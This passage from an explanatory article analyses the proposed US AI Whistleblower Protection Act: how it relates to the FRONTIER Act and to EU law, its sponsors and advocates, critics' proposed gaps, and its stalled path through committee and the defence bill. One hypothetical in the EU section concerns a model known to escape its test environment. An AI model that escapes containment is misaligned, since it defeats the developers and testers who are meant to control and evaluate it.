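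Its limits on state law are narrower than the draft's. They cover transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so SB 53's whistleblower section would probably survive. But the engineer might lose the easier route under SB 53, because California could no longer enforce some of the transparency rules the company might have broken.

The FRONTIER Act would help the engineer more if Congress also passed Grassley's bill. The act would require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, so a developer that ignored its framework would violate federal law. Such a violation is an AI violation under Grassley's bill, and the engineer would not have to prove that the danger was substantial and specific.

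EU law already works in much the same way. Its whistleblower directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 that has included breaches of the AI Act. The directive generally doesn't cover dangers that break no rule. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model known to escape its test environment could be a breach. An engineer in Paris could report it to the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models. The directive probably wouldn't protect an engineer in San Francisco who wrote to Congress, even if the company sold the model in Europe.

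The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. The Paris engineer could go public if the authorities failed to act in time, generally within three months, or if the engineer had reasonable grounds to believe that the public was in imminent danger. Once the engineer showed that the firing followed a protected report, the employer would have to prove that it had other, justified reasons for the firing. The directive shields whistleblowers from liability for breaking an NDA if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach of law. Compensation depends on national law, and the directive does not require double back pay.

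## Supporters, critics and the attempt to pass the bill

Grassley introduced the bill with five cosponsors: Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, and Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, had joined them by May 2026, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version.

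Coons's main concern is that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons's office, presents the bill as a companion to his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give regulators and researchers information that only the companies now have about the dangers of technology. Schatz made a similar point more briefly. Obernolte put national security first and said people who find threats in AI systems must be able to speak up as the technology becomes part of the country's infrastructure.

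The announcement from Chuck Grassley's office included no statements from Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley or Lieu. Some of the sponsors clearly disagree about regulating AI. In May 2025 Obernolte voted for a House budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 for an amendment, led by Blackburn, that removed the ban. Hawley has proposed making developers submit their most advanced models to federal evaluation before release. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that Obernolte's June 2026 draft with Lori Trahan, which would override state AI laws, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

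The whistleblower bill avoids these disputes. It requires no licence, safety test or published plan, and it creates no new regulator. Senators who want strict rules can expect whistleblowers to supply evidence of the need for them, while those who prefer light regulation can offer the bill as a substitute for stricter rules. The sponsors also don't have to agree on which AI dangers are serious, because courts would decide whether each warning was substantial and specific enough.

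### Advocates, former staff and companies

Six organisations endorsed the bill at its introduction. The National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Anti-Fraud Coalition work on whistleblowing or fraud, while the Center for AI Policy, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation work on AI policy. Sunny Gandhi of Encode argued that engineers and researchers are the first to spot dangerous flaws. Jacklyn DeMar of The Anti-Fraud Coalition added that insiders could protect investors too.

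Stephen Kohn, chair of the National Whistleblower Center's board, said companies were rushing unsafe technology to market for profit at the expense of national security (quoted in Lee, 2025, *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers*). Kohn represented the OpenAI whistleblowers in 2024, so he knows the problem first-hand, but his law firm could gain work from the bill.

Later in 2025, 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), which has jurisdiction over the bill. They included the Center for Democracy & Technology, the National Employment Law Project and the Young People's Alliance. The groups argued that insiders, rather than regulators, had consistently been among the first to warn about new technology, "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal", according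 to Grassley's office. Their examples were engineers who exposed the release of powerful models without proper safeguards, former staff who revealed data on harm to young people, and researchers who came forward after companies ignored serious risks.

These examples support the bill's protection of warnings about dangers that break no law. They give less support to leaving the press off its list of approved recipients, because the groups said such disclosures informed the public as well as policymakers. The bill also meets only part of what current and former lab employees requested in their 2024 open letter, which sought protection for going public as a last resort.

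No AI developer or trade association appears among the six original endorsers or the 22 signatories, though this does not show that the industry opposes the bill. Anthropic, for example, endorsed California's SB 53, which has its own whistleblower section, in September 2025. Two months earlier, it had proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower laws would apply. That proposal would help an employee expose a false statement, but it would not help an employee whose company was honest about a dangerous model.

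### What critics would change

Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far, but in August 2026 they identified three gaps in it. One is that companies could keep writing the NDAs that the bill makes unenforceable. A researcher deciding whether to speak may fear a ruinous lawsuit even if the company would eventually lose. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know that the agreements cannot be enforced.

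Their model for a solution is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bans such agreements. The agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. An agency can therefore enforce such a ban, although companies were evidently still writing these agreements nine years after the KBR case. An AI version would need a regulator that could penalise companies before anyone had suffered retaliation, and the bill might lose some support among opponents of regulation as a result. Requiring companies to tell employees their rights, as SB 53 does, would be a smaller change and would address the lack of awareness that the auditors found.

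Another gap, which would be the hardest of the three to close, concerns people the company does not pay. AI companies rely partly on outside researchers to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, and can revoke a researcher's access after an unwelcome finding. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years. But the bill's remedies are designed for employees, and an unpaid academic has no job to regain or back pay to double. Congress would have to create a different remedy, such as restored access or protection from lawsuits. It would also have to let companies cut off researchers who misuse their systems, which Sayidali and colleagues accept can be fair.

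The remaining gap is equity. Employees of a private company usually cannot sell their shares on the open market, so they depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges for someone to buy them. The company decides when these happen and can use that control to press employees into signing restrictive agreements. Sayidali and colleagues want the bill to include a sentence stating that taking back equity is unlawful retaliation. That sentence would have covered the threat Daniel Kokotajlo faced in 2024. However, a company could also let a whistleblower keep their shares but exclude them from the next tender offer, so the sentence should cover exclusion too.

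Even with those changes, whistleblowers could struggle to prove why a company had punished them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The bill's burdens of proof would help her in such a dispute, but only if her warning qualified for protection.

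Sophie Luskin, a Princeton researcher who previously worked in whistleblower law, proposes a different change. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, she argues that the bill should also protect employees who report that a company has broken its own safety and security protocols, and cites OpenAI's allegedly rushed testing of GPT-4o as an example. A strong argument for this change is that an employee can usually identify a skipped test more easily than prove how dangerous the model is. However, a company could reduce its exposure by writing vaguer protocols. Congress could limit that by requiring developers to publish detailed ones, as the FRONTIER Act would.

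Luskin also notes that the bill offers no financial rewards. She reports that whistleblower tips led to about 70 per cent, or nearly $53 billion, of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. That is good evidence that insiders can expose wrongdoing, but those insiders could claim a share of the money, and AI whistleblowers could not. Rewards would be hard to add because Congress normally funds them from penalties, and the bill imposes none. Luskin adds that Congress usually creates rewards when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

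Companies could object that the bill is too broad. Its definition of AI includes systems that learn, work without much human oversight or imitate human thinking, and it protects reports of any federal violation connected with their use. A bank employee who complained that lending software discriminated against applicants could therefore sue under a law that its sponsors presented mainly as a response to dangers at AI companies. The courts' narrow reading of the danger standard would keep out many weak claims about lawful risks, but reports of federal violations face no such limit. Congress could start by narrowing that category if it wanted a narrower bill.

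Trade secrets raise a more serious concern. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to proposals that would give the government wider rights over contractors' technical data. Those proposals concern procurement, but an AI company could make a similar complaint about employees giving its secrets to officials. Federal law makes it a crime for agency staff to disclose trade secrets without authority. Members of Congress have more freedom because the Constitution protects what they say in debate, and the bill allows reports to any of them. A report explaining how to steal an advanced model could do great damage if it leaked from a congressional office. Congress could reduce the risk by setting up a secure channel for such reports while still protecting people who use other channels.

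### In committee

The Senate referred the bill to the HELP Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. His own committee, Judiciary, has no control over it, so he needed Cassidy to schedule a vote. BillTrack50 listed no further action a year later, and the Senate bill was still in committee in July 2026. Most bills never leave committee, so the delay does not show that Cassidy opposes this one.

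In the House, Representative Obernolte put his version into section 113 of his *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Being part of a larger package can help a small bill pass, but this package ties the whistleblower section to the dispute over state law that Grassley's bill avoids.

### The defence bill amendment

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to bypass the committee by proposing to add the protections to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

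They describe the amendment as nearly identical to Grassley's bill but say it goes further by covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies. The bill already covers independent contractors and offers reinstatement and double back pay. The amendment might still add something, for instance by protecting an outside testing firm's employees against retaliation by the AI company as well as by their own employer. But if the two texts are nearly identical, the difference is probably small.

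The Congressional Record for 24 June 2026 lists two amendments from Grassley and Coons, SA 6115 and SA 6444, with no description of either. The Senate ordered both to "lie on the table", which keeps an amendment on file until a senator calls it up. Filing an amendment is easy, and senators submitted more than 500 that day. Grassley sponsored or cosponsored more than a dozen of them.

Few amendments could expect a separate vote. When the Senate passed the previous year's NDAA, it voted individually on 17 amendments and approved another 48 less controversial ones as a package (Roll Call, 2025). A bipartisan whistleblower measure would have suited such a package. But the senators who assemble these packages normally seek agreement from the committees responsible for each subject, so HELP's leaders could still have kept it out.

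The Senate did not reach that stage in the summer. On 14 July a motion to move towards debating the defence bill received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Democrats blocked it because they objected to President Donald Trump's war in Iran, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Coons's own party therefore held up the whistleblower amendment for reasons unrelated to AI. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, after deciding to attach a disputed voter identification measure.

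LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* shows that Republicans tried again in late July to bring up the Senate bill, without any vote on amendments. The full Senate had apparently still not passed it by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's text with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

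The whistleblower protections could become law without a separate Senate vote. In several recent years the Senate has not passed its own defence bill, and the leaders of the two Armed Services committees have negotiated a final text for both chambers to approve. The leaders can add amendments that never reached the floor. The Chamber of Commerce was already lobbying them in October and supported language on retail crime from a package of Senate amendments. As of 5 December 2026, Grassley and Coons's amendment appears to have received no vote, and there is no public sign that the negotiators have accepted it.

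### What changes in January 2027

If the final defence bill omits the protections, Grassley's bill will expire with this Congress. Its sponsors could reintroduce the same text, which would go back to committee. Coons or another Democrat could then lead it as a member of the majority. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent and HELP's senior member on the Democratic side, is in line to replace Cassidy as chairman. He has strongly criticised the AI industry and may be more willing than Cassidy to hold a vote.

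Democratic control would not be enough to pass the bill, because most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill. Republican sponsors would therefore remain valuable, and Grassley's term runs until January 2029.

Grassley would have had to give up the Judiciary chair even if Republicans had kept the Senate, because their rules limit a senator to six years as chairman of the same committee. He served four years between 2015 and 2019 and later returned for two more. From the minority he could still introduce bills and receive disclosures, but he could no longer call the committee's hearings. As with OpenAI in 2024, he could write to a company but not subpoena it on his own.
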